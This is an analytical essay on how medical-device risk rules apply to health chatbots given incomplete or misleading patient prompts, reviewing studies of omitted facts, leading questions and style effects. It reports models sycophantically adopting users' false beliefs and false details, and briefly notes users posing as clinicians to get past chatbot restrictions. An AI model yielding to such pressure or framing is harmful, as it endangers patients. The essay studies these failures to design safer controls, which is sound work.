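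The objection has some support in the FDA's definition, which requires an action "different from that expected by the manufacturer". Read literally, this means that if a manufacturer knows patients forget to mention their medicines, the omission is expected and so is not a use error. But *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) presents the FDA's own table for listing use errors, which describes them as "predicted wrong actions". The "expected" action therefore has to be the one the design relies on, even if the manufacturer predicts a different one. The IEC test avoids this problem because it depends only on the result.

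The man's case meets IEC's definition of a use error. He expected a painkiller that was safe for him, and the manufacturer presumably intended to recommend one. He does not know that anything has gone wrong, but according to IEC's notes a user may be unaware of a use error. Under the FDA's wording, his case depends on whether the "result" is the answer on the screen, which he may have expected, or the bleed, which he did not. The bleed seems the better reading, because the definition is about actions that cause or could cause harm.

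So a manufacturer only needs to list the facts on which a safe answer depends, not write a model sentence. For a painkiller, that list includes the other medicines the person takes. The objection does succeed for wording. If two people supply the same facts in different words and only one of them gets safe advice, neither has made a use error, and the tool is at fault.

### Use error or device failure?

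Someone could accept all this and still say that the chatbot just gave a bad answer. According to another IEC note, a malfunction that causes an unexpected result is not a use error.

Whether this is right depends on how the conversation went. If the man mentions warfarin and the tool suggests ibuprofen anyway, the device has failed and he has done nothing wrong. If the tool asks whether he takes a blood thinner and he mistakenly says no, that is a use error, although a badly worded question may have contributed. If he doesn't mention the drug and the tool doesn't ask, both omissions help cause the bad answer. Calling the missing question a malfunction is a stretch, since the software did what its developers built it to do.

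A diagram in the FDA's 2016 guidance shows use-related hazards and device-failure hazards as overlapping sets, and the unprompted advice to take ibuprofen belongs in the overlap. The agency's definition of use error excludes only results caused by device failure alone.

A manufacturer can check whether a bad answer comes from the device or the interaction by running the same question with and without the missing fact. If only the incomplete version gets dangerous advice, the problem lies in the interaction. This matters because a company that classifies every bad answer as a device failure will probably test the model's accuracy on complete questions. The tool may do very well on those, and the tests will miss cases like the man with the sore knee.

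### Partial accounts as normal use

Granting that the man made no error, and seeing what follows, answers all three objections better than arguing over whether he made one.

If a product for the general public opens by inviting users to describe their problem in their own words, a user who does so has used the device as instructed, which is normal use. The FDA's list of user characteristics that affect whether someone can operate a device includes memory, literacy, emotional state and health literacy. A manufacturer that reads the list will expect partial accounts from a large share of its customers. Many people who leave out a medicine they take will do so because they do not know that it matters, and that may be why they are asking.

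If a partial account is normal use, the manufacturer's position is worse. The requirements for devices in Great Britain, set out in MHRA guidance, begin by demanding that a device not compromise patients' safety "under the conditions and for the purposes intended", and that any remaining risks be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. Reducing the risk of use error is one part of meeting that demand. A dangerous answer to a partial account would therefore count directly against the product's basic safety, and the manufacturer could not argue that the user departed from the instructions or that the use was abnormal. Any accuracy figure it publishes should describe answers to questions as people really write them, because that is the use it invited.

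This overstates the legal difference, because the EU regulation covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The main change is that it becomes harder to blame the user. The reply also doesn't cover every kind of prompt fault. Someone who misreads a clear question and gives the wrong answer has made an ordinary use error, and the user who asked the insulin app about a mole did so without being invited to.

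A company could try to avoid responsibility for the man's omission by adding a line to its instructions that tells users always to list their medicines. The omission would then depart from the instructions and become a use error. The company would gain little, because it has to control use errors too, and the EU's order of priorities puts design changes before written warnings. Relying on users is still tempting, and *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) describes the risk measures proposed until then for medical language models as focusing on extensive user training and the user's liability. Hospital staff could at least conceivably be trained, but for a member of the public asking about a sore knee, training would amount to a paragraph of instructions that he will not read.

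The man's prompt belongs in the risk file whether it is normal use, a use error or partly a device failure. The classification affects which team works on it, how they test it and what the manufacturer can say afterwards.

### The warfarin question as a row in a risk table

A use-related risk analysis is a table with a row for each task a user performs with the device. Fiala and Maiorana told companies to include every user task, mark the critical ones and update the table as new risks come to light. Here is how the man's question might look in the FDA's columns, laid out vertically to fit the page.

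| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Get advice on a painkiller that is safe to take with current medicines |
| Possible use error | The user does not mention that he takes warfarin |
| Hazardous situation | The user has a recommendation for ibuprofen and no reason to doubt it |
| Potential harm | Serious bleeding, for example in the stomach or brain |
| Severity of harm | Serious: life-threatening |
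| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | The tool asks about blood thinners, in plain words and with brand names, before it names any painkiller, and gives no recommendation until it has an answer |
| Validation method | Simulated use by members of the public who play a patient on warfarin and do not know what the test is about |

The task entry needs the most care. If the manufacturer had written "Ask a question about pain", the man would have completed the task without error and the next cell would be empty. The error becomes visible only when the task includes the result the user wants, a painkiller he can safely take. A pump's tasks follow from its buttons, but a chatbot's manufacturer has to decide what counts as a task, and a narrow choice can unintentionally hide a hazard.

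Severity is easier to judge. The 2022 draft guidance defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment. A major bleed on warfarin easily qualifies, so the task is critical no matter how rarely the error occurs.

It would be a mistake to argue from rarity in any case. Take some invented figures. A tool answers a million questions about painkillers in a year, 1 in 100 comes from someone on warfarin, half of those people leave it out, and the tool then suggests ibuprofen or a similar drug 40% of the time:

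1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2,000 people with dangerous advice

Not all of them would take the drug, and most of those who did would not bleed. Still, that is one bad answer in 500, and a tester who tried 100 typical painkiller questions would have about an 82% chance of seeing none. The manufacturer can't do much about how many customers take warfarin, but it can lower the 40%, and it can reduce the share who leave the drug out by asking whether they take it. Researchers have started to work on estimates of this kind. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework*, a November 2025 preprint, describes a way to map the path from a language model's hazards to the resulting harms within existing device risk analysis, using simulation to quantify the uncertainty.

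The control in the table also needs its own row. Suppose the tool asks, "Are you taking an anticoagulant?" The man takes warfarin every evening but has never heard the word "anticoagulant" and thinks of his tablets as heart pills, so he types "no". Because the tool did ask, his answer is a use error by any definition. It is also arguably more dangerous than the original omission, because the tool now has false information and may present its recommendation with more confidence. The entry therefore specifies plain words and brand names. The Johner Institute uses the phrase "wrong mental model" for a user who means well but misunderstands the device, and a man who assumes that the tool can see his prescriptions would be another example.

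### Starting from what the model can do

A risk table of this kind begins with tasks, which a manufacturer normally takes from the intended use. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, Journal of Law, Medicine and Ethics, 2025) argues that this order, which it calls "forward-walking", breaks down for language models adapted to medicine. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer states the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, estimates and reduces the risks that follow from them, and then monitors the product on the market. If the initial statement is incomplete, the later steps will be incomplete too.

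They illustrate this with an imaginary tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer a patient for suspected lung cancer. The manufacturer intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks for a report on signs of cancer. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess based on the patient's notes. The model answers both, but the second prompt turns a lung cancer tool into one for lung disease in general, a use the manufacturer never assessed. The prompts also carry other risks. Each doctor asks about a diagnosis they already suspect, and if the notes leave something out, the model will keep to patterns that follow from what it received.

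Onitiu and colleagues propose that manufacturers start with what a model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions, then ask which users, hazards and uses could arise from those abilities, and only then settle on an intended use. Along the way, manufacturers would work out which questions the model suits and how users need to phrase them. They would also document the trade-offs that remain. One of these bears directly on incomplete prompts, since Onitiu and colleagues cite evidence that prompts with too little information make fabricated answers worse. Finally, manufacturers would plan how to monitor the model once many people are using it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management*, the proposal would work within existing regulation.

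This helps with prompt faults, but I have a reservation. Working out how users need to phrase a question is good practice if the manufacturer then builds the result into the tool, so that it asks for whatever is missing. If the result is a page of advice for doctors on writing prompts, the burden is back on the user. Onitiu and colleagues mention the view that prompting will become an essential skill for health professionals, and their proposal would allow either outcome.

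In a published reply, critics accepted that language models have unusually broad abilities but doubted that the problem is new. They argued that doctors have long used devices and drugs outside their intended uses, and that regulators have come to accept this. They also thought it very hard to tell in advance which uses are reasonably foreseeable, and feared that a duty to plan for all of them would be unworkable. They preferred to rely more on monitoring, some of it by hospitals, and worried about giving manufacturers even more influence over how regulators judge their products.

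The comparison with off-label use is weaker than it looks. When a surgeon uses a scalpel for an operation its maker never considered, the surgeon supplies the knowledge and makes the decision, and a scalpel cannot be designed to prevent this. But the lung cancer tool itself does the unintended task when it evaluates an abscess, and its maker could have designed it to decline.

The worry about workability is more serious, but it applies much more to predicting uses than to predicting missing facts. A manufacturer cannot list everything people will ask, but once it knows that its tool will recommend painkillers, it can list the facts that make one dangerous, such as blood thinners, kidney disease, a past stomach ulcer, pregnancy and allergy. A pharmacist could write most of that list in an afternoon. The company may not know that its tool recommends painkillers at all, particularly if it built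 the product for something else. It is more likely to find out before its customers do if it begins by testing what the model can do.

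## What patients and clinicians leave out or get wrong

A manufacturer can learn how its model will answer by testing it, but it has to study people to learn what they will type. The risk file has to cover predictable misuse, so whether prompt faults belong in it depends partly on how regularly they occur. Researchers have studied members of the public acting out an illness, logs of real conversations, and common search engine questions, but they have studied doctors much less.

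### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms at home. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a person in each scenario should consider.

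The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming any one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

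The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario straight to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47%, calculated from the odds | About the same as the chatbot users |

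Chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who had a search engine, even though the models could name one about 95% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and people in all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

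Incomplete prompts account for only part of this gap. The models' replies included at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+. These rates average about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the full scenario, and missing information could have caused that drop. At least another 34 points were lost afterwards, when people had a relevant condition on the screen but left it out of their answer. Fuller prompts would do little to reduce this second loss. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them.

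To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. With a sample this small, the true rate of partial first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The result is still striking because participants had a written account of the illness to work from, although it included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so they had to judge what mattered, as a patient does.

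Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be "related to stress", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One appeared to withhold information on purpose and later used it to check the model's suggestions.

The models made mistakes of their own. Twice, a model focused on a term in the message that was not central to the problem ("pre-eclampsia" in one case, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). Twice, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In the most serious example, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Because both users supplied much the same facts, a manufacturer could not reasonably record the opposite advice as a use error.

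### Health questions in real chat logs

The people in the Oxford trial were completing a task for £2.25, whereas Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied people who had their own reasons for asking chatbots about health. They started with two large public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M, and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to remove homework, fiction and anything unrelated to health. They then removed duplicates and unsuitable conversations, some of them by hand. The resulting dataset, HealthChat-11K, has about 11,000 conversations and 25,000 user messages. With two clinicians, they listed things users do in a message, such as describing a symptom or asking about a treatment, and had Gemini label every message. A human checker judged 84% of the broad labels correct.

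Paruchuri and colleagues describe a pattern in which users ask for a diagnosis or treatment and only afterwards disclose the relevant history. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something the patient could act on. The paper gives examples of missing context but no rate. The dataset also gives reason to expect omitted facts to stay missing, since 55% of the conversations had a single turn. Some of those will have been general questions, such as what a vasectomy is, that don't require a medical history.

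They did count leading questions. A leading question about treatment, as they define it, proposes the answer, such as by asking whether a particular drug will work for a condition instead of what would work best. About 23% of messages asking for treatment advice were leading questions, and about a third of conversations seeking such advice contained at least one. These questions are a worry because language models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which is known as sycophancy.

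Many leading questions are harmless because the drug they suggest is a sensible choice. To estimate how many suggest an inappropriate treatment, two clinicians reviewed 75 of them. One judged 26 of the proposed treatments inappropriate and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18, half of those that either flagged. If we count only those 18 and allow for the roughly 12% of messages that the software wrongly labelled as leading, about one treatment question in twenty steers the chatbot toward a treatment that two clinicians would both reject. In one conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on a child at home. The model correctly replied that only a professional should do it, but then explained how to do it.

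Some users in the logs also pose as clinicians to get past a chatbot's restrictions on health advice. The researchers dropped non-English conversations from HealthChat-11K. Some of the conversations are years old, and people who know that researchers will publish their messages may be more guarded than usual.

### What chatbots do with a bare question

Neither of these studies measured how often an incomplete question gets a dangerous answer. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They used common searches generated by a search engine to collect 222 questions on general medicine, women's health and children's health. Between September and December 2024, they typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of four chatbots and got 888 answers. Each question went to one physician,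 who rated all four answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | Between Claude's rate and GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (15 answers came from Llama 3.0) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

An answer was rated "problematic" if it was worse than a written reply from a board-certified doctor in the field, and "unsafe" if it contained something that could harm a patient who acted on it.

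The most common fault was failing to ask for the patient's history, which the physicians recorded only when it had made the answer worse. In many of the examples, the person asking would have known the missing fact. When a parent asked what to do about a constipated child without giving the child's age, GPT-4o did not ask for it and suggested water or diluted fruit juice for the baby, although babies under six months should not have water. All four chatbots gave a problematic answer to a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. Other questions contained a diagnosis that might have been wrong. Someone who asked how to treat "pregnancy sciatica" got advice on sciatica that did not mention early labour, which can also cause back pain.

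The design probably exaggerates how little people tell a chatbot. Search questions tend to be short, and most of these were shorter than the average message in HealthChat-11K, which was 24 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Nobody could answer follow-up questions either. With only one physician per question, we also can't tell how much a second would have agreed, and the clinicians in the HealthChat study often disagreed. But people commonly search for these questions, so a manufacturer could hardly say that it did not expect them.

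### Clinicians as users

The evidence on doctors is thinner than the evidence on patients, and most of it comes from exercises with invented cases.

In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 American physicians who had worked through mock cases with GPT-4, then classified the chat logs of 253 cases from two randomised trials. Doctors either pasted in the whole case, pasted selected parts, summarised it in their own words, or typed short queries as if into a search engine. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common.

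Doctors who left things out usually did so on purpose. Some thought too much text would overwhelm the chatbot. Others wanted to keep it from "going down rabbit holes", or did not want to hand over all of their thinking. A doctor who trims a case to help the software has what the Johner Institute calls a wrong mental model of it, since doctors who tried both summarizing and pasting the whole case found that pasting gave more detailed answers. One physician noticed that the chatbot, given the full text, picked up points the physician had "glossed over" in a summary.

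Omissions had no clear effect on the doctors' scores. None of the four approaches was associated with higher scores, although the researchers had expected fuller input to help. The scores measured the doctor's final answer, not the chatbot's, so doctors may have received poorer replies and made up for them from experience, which patients usually cannot do. These results don't establish that clinicians' omissions are harmless, since the trials tested a few dozen doctors on cases where the complete facts were in front of them.

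Chat logs from another trial, on treating chest pain, were similar. According to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, many physicians pasted the case into ChatGPT, and others asked summarised or more probing questions.

We can't tell from these trials how often an error in a medical record ends up in a prompt, because researchers wrote the cases and the doctors had no real record to copy from. Doctors evidently have a habit of pasting whole documents, and one who pastes a letter with a wrong allergy list will pass on the mistake. Studies of larger samples of real use have mostly looked at other things. Qiu et al. (2025) analysed 106,942 queries from physicians to generative AI tools and found sensitive information in 2.68% of them, which helps in judging privacy but not whether a query left out the patient's kidney disease. A newer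 trial, now part of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), gave 101 physicians access to GPT-5.4 in April 2026. It used the chat transcripts to count messages, as a measure of whether the doctors had used the AI at all.

### Do sick people write like trial participants?

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios their participants acted out lacked the urgency and stress of a real illness. Real patients might do better, because they care about the answer and can check their own symptoms when a chatbot asks. They might also do worse, because pain and fear make it harder to write a careful message and because, unlike the participants, they aren't given a page of relevant facts.

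The format of a test can distort the results too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five recent models picked the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time when the prompt made them choose a letter from a list, and 70.1% of the time in a more natural format. Some of the failures that researchers have blamed on models may therefore come from the question format. This problem applies less to the Oxford trial, in which people wrote to the chatbots freely.

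Evidence from people with their own complaints answers the objection better. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full histories from December 2022 to February 2026. Of some 200,000 conversations, 15,555 were about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower. The share of health conversations that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

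They then scored the replies again, giving the judge a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for that person. Fitness advice changed the most, because an exercise plan that suits a healthy adult can injure someone with a surgical history. The man with the sore knee is in this situation, or close to it. The user has typed the relevant fact before, but the answer he gets today doesn't take it into account.

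I trust the direction of this result more than its size. An AI judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may mark down any advice, even if the illnesses aren't relevant to it, and no clinician checked the scores. The participants were also paid online workers who agreed to share their chats.

Two other papers on real patients support this. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies at Google in which 163 people asked a chatbot their own health questions. They concluded from the interviews that a chatbot needs to ask for details that people may not volunteer or know to share. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) covers 1,192 messages from patients to a chatbot across 956 health care visits. In 81.5% of the conversations, the patient sent one message and got one reply, so the chatbot never received any details the patient had left out.

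### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The Oxford and 888-answer studies tested models from 2024, which companies have since replaced. No published study appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with human participants on models from 2026.

A new model does not change what people know about their own health or think worth mentioning, so their first message is likely to be as incomplete as before. The model could, however, ask better follow-up questions or detect that something is missing. There is some recent evidence on this, though it comes from scripted conversations.

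On 28 July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, gave three current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the opening lines of four physician-written cases, each of which was vague or made the problem sound minor. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient reported vomiting and said it might be food poisoning. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can cause a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. All three models suggested home care, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines.

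In 8 of the 12 first replies, the models asked three or more questions about urgency, but the questions often came in the same message as the advice. Someone who feels ill and stops reading after the bland diet advice will miss them. When a case opened with chest pain, all three models led with emergency warnings and questions, so the mistakes came in response to messages that sounded harmless. Four cases and three models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the physicians chose openings that would invite the mistake.

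Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared versions of ChatGPT in real use. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may bring harder questions to a model they trust more, so this does not prove that the newer versions gave worse advice. But the results make it difficult to argue that upgrades had solved the problem by early 2026.

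Misleading framing also still affects recent products. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shifted its advice in borderline cases, mostly toward less urgent care, when the case description included family or friends playing down the symptoms. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no model fully corrected more than 30% of the false beliefs researchers planted in questions about cancer.

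### Which prompt faults are foreseeable

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can call a behavior foreseeable without knowing how often it occurs, and by the Johner Institute's rule of thumb one known case is enough. It still helps to separate the user errors researchers have observed from those that only seem likely.

| Prompt fault | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Patient omits a relevant fact | 16 of 30 first messages that Bean and colleagues read; real conversations too | Foreseeable |
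| Leading question about a treatment | About 23% of treatment messages in HealthChat-11K | Foreseeable |
| Ambiguous description | Common searches, such as how to treat "white patches" | Foreseeable; frequency in chats unknown |
| Question outside the tool's purpose | Health questions made up 5% to 12% of the ChatGPT histories, depending on the country | Foreseeable wherever the tool accepts free text |
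| Deliberate deception | Users posing as clinicians in chat logs | Foreseeable; frequency unknown |
| Clinician omits facts from a summary | Interviews and chat logs from invented cases | Foreseeable; effect on patients unknown |
| Patient plays down a symptom | Scripted cases only | Plausible |
| False fact, such as a weight in the wrong unit | Known from other devices, not measured in these chats | Plausible |
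| Error copied from a medical record | Doctors paste whole cases, but the test cases came from researchers | Plausible |

Severity matters more than frequency here, so not knowing how often the last three happen is a poor reason to put them off. If the tool took a child's weight in pounds for kilograms, a dose calculated by weight would more than double.

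## What a manufacturer can do about a bad prompt

When a manufacturer lists a prompt fault as foreseeable, its duty to prevent that fault extends only to what it can reasonably control. This depends largely on how much the faulty prompt changes the answer and how much of that change a risk control removes. Researchers have measured the effect of faulty prompts much more often than the effect of risk controls.

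### How far a faulty prompt moves the answer

The usual way to test how a model handles a bad prompt is to take a case with a known answer, alter the prompt and compare the results. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues planted one made-up laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease in each of 300 invented patient cases. They gave the cases to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the false detail. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Removing the randomness from the models' answers made no significant difference.

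A model can detect a made-up test because no textbook mentions it. If a doctor pastes in a letter with another patient's allergy list, the error is harder to detect because the allergies are real and nothing in the letter looks odd.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models requests that made no sense. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the generic and brand names of the same painkiller, so nobody can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. Given requests of this kind about 50 drugs, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied all 50 times, and the smaller Llama 3 model complied 47 times. The larger Llama 3 model refused most often, but only 21 times. The same group had already shown that all five models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a manufacturer that tested only what its model knows would have missed the problem.

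Those models are old, but the weakness remains. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the current free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants. In each test, a model read one of 1,391 cases, rewritten in the patient's voice, and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then insisted three times that the patient had a particular condition, without adding any symptoms.

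| Patient's wrong belief | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it | GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition close to the right one | 10.7% | 15.7% | 32.1% |
| An invented disease | 0% | 2.8% | Not given; 50.0% for Gemma 3, the worst reported |

The newer models clearly resist nonsense better, but they are less steady than the table suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close condition, usually to something the patient had not proposed. Many of the cases were hard, so some of the first diagnoses were probably wrong and worth changing, but the patient had given the model no new reason to change them. Across the nine models, a patient who only expressed doubt shifted the diagnosis more often than most of those who named a disease.

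Manoranjan and colleagues begin with the real case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia who came to believe through an AI that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. His son got contrary opinions from two doctors whose study the AI had cited and misdescribed. By the time Riley relented it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

#### Tone and spelling

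People also write in different styles, which should not affect medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine changes to patients' messages that did not alter the medical facts, such as adding typos or extra spaces, switching to capitals, or making the language more anxious or more colourful. They then asked four models, the largest of them GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home. The advice changed about 7 percentage points more often than when they asked the same question again, and about 13 points more often for colourful language. In simulated conversations, the models' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points.

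Style may sway doctors too, so in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) the same group, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, compared 7,356 judgements from ten physicians with the answers of five models. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original messages, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but its accuracy fell 10 points when the language became colourful. Because a rewrite can accidentally change the medical content, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after. In those cases, averaged over four kinds of rewriting, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and that of a smaller model, Qwen2.5, fell by 13.

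The two papers report errors in opposite directions. In the first, altered messages led models to send home more people who needed care. In the second, models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. The papers used different models and reference answers, which may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer cannot correct for writing style by making the whole product more cautious, because it does not know whether the next model will recommend too little care or too much.

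#### A friend who says it is nothing

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports the best-known test of a finished product, which Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues ran over three days in January 2026. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as test results, and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered false reassurance or false alarm. Each of the resulting 960 prompts asked for one of four answers, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department".

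In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, the friend's comment raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range. The comment had no significant effect in clear-cut cases. On this evidence, it is a milder prompt fault than a missing fact.

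News reports covered a different finding, that ChatGPT Health sent 33 of 64 emergencies to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of to the emergency department. The 64 cases involved only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous build-up of acid in diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on textbook emergencies such as stroke, the product made no such error in 128 responses.

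*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports a retest of six newer models, but not of ChatGPT Health. The original prompts required a letter as the answer and prohibited clarifying questions. With those prompts, the newer models rated 17% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. With a message written as a patient might write it, the figure was 50% when the models replied in their own words and 21% when they had to reply with a single letter. All the free-text misses were advice to see someone that day, which was scored as the 24-to-48-hour category. The 52% headline figure is therefore a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The retest also reversed an earlier result by the same researchers, because across all 60 original cases the models did slightly worse in a natural format (78.7%) than in the exam format (81.8%). It left out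 the friend's comment, so the evidence for that effect still comes only from the original test.

### Design controls

European law puts safe design first. For a language model tool, this means changing how the software handles a poor prompt before the user sees an answer.

The simplest design makes the missing fact irrelevant. The Alberta cancer board did this by switching to pumps that have no rate to enter. A tool that suggested rest, a warm pack and paracetamol for a sore knee, and never named ibuprofen unprompted, would give the man on warfarin reasonable advice whether or not he mentioned the warfarin. Doctors generally prefer paracetamol for people on warfarin, although regular high doses can strengthen warfarin's effect. But many questions have no answer that is safe for nearly everyone, and some people need the stronger drug.

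A manufacturer can use hidden instructions to tell the model to be wary of false details. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* calls this a built-in warning prompt, though it warns the model and not the patient. Omar and colleagues found that one such instruction cut the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for the best model, GPT-4o, fell from 53% to 23%.

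Chen and colleagues got better results on a narrower problem. When they told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 illogical requests and gave the right reason. They note that this does not scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact exposes each bad request. Instructions are easy to add and worth having, but a control that fails to stop nearly a quarter of planted errors even in the best case is not enough for a critical task.

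**Structured intake** puts a form with required fields before the chat. The form can ask for age, weight (with the unit printed beside the box), pregnancy and current medicines, and the chat starts only when the user has filled it in. The insulin app d-Nav already collects glucose readings this way. Users can still enter wrong information in a required field.

The ChatGPT Health test gives indirect evidence of how much fuller information helps. Adding laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings raised the share of correct recommendations from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from people with minor problems, whom the product had been sending to a doctor needlessly. The error rate for emergencies was higher with the extra data (56.2% against 46.9%), though the difference could be due to chance. In one asthma case, the product's response identified a rising carbon dioxide level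 as an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. So a form helps most when a rule determines what to do with each entry, as a pump's maximum dose does.

**Reading the record.** If the tool can see the patient's medication list, the man does not have to remember or understand anything. The model must still trust the list over the user, and some models do not. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) tested a small medical model, MedGemma 1.5, by giving it a patient's hospital record and having a user contradict the record with growing insistence. The model gave way in 570 of 600 conversations. In the paper's example, the record shows a blood value of 4.2, the user claims it is 6.2, and the model agrees and recommends a drug the patient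 does not need.

One remedy is to detect when a user is pressuring the model and only then adjust its internal signals in the direction associated with standing firm. With this change, the model held out longer in 551 of 570 conversations. But holding out is sometimes wrong, because records contain errors and a patient who says she stopped a drug last month may be correct. When the record and the user disagree about something that affects safety, the better design is to point out the conflict and ask the user about it.

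**Asking before answering.** A pharmacist would ask the man what else he takes before selling him anything. Models can ask too, but Hua and colleagues found that many do so late or not at all. In the retest of the triage cases, 37% of the free-text replies contained a direct question, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. If a manufacturer builds on someone else's model, how often its product asks questions will therefore depend on that model, unless the manufacturer sets its own rule.

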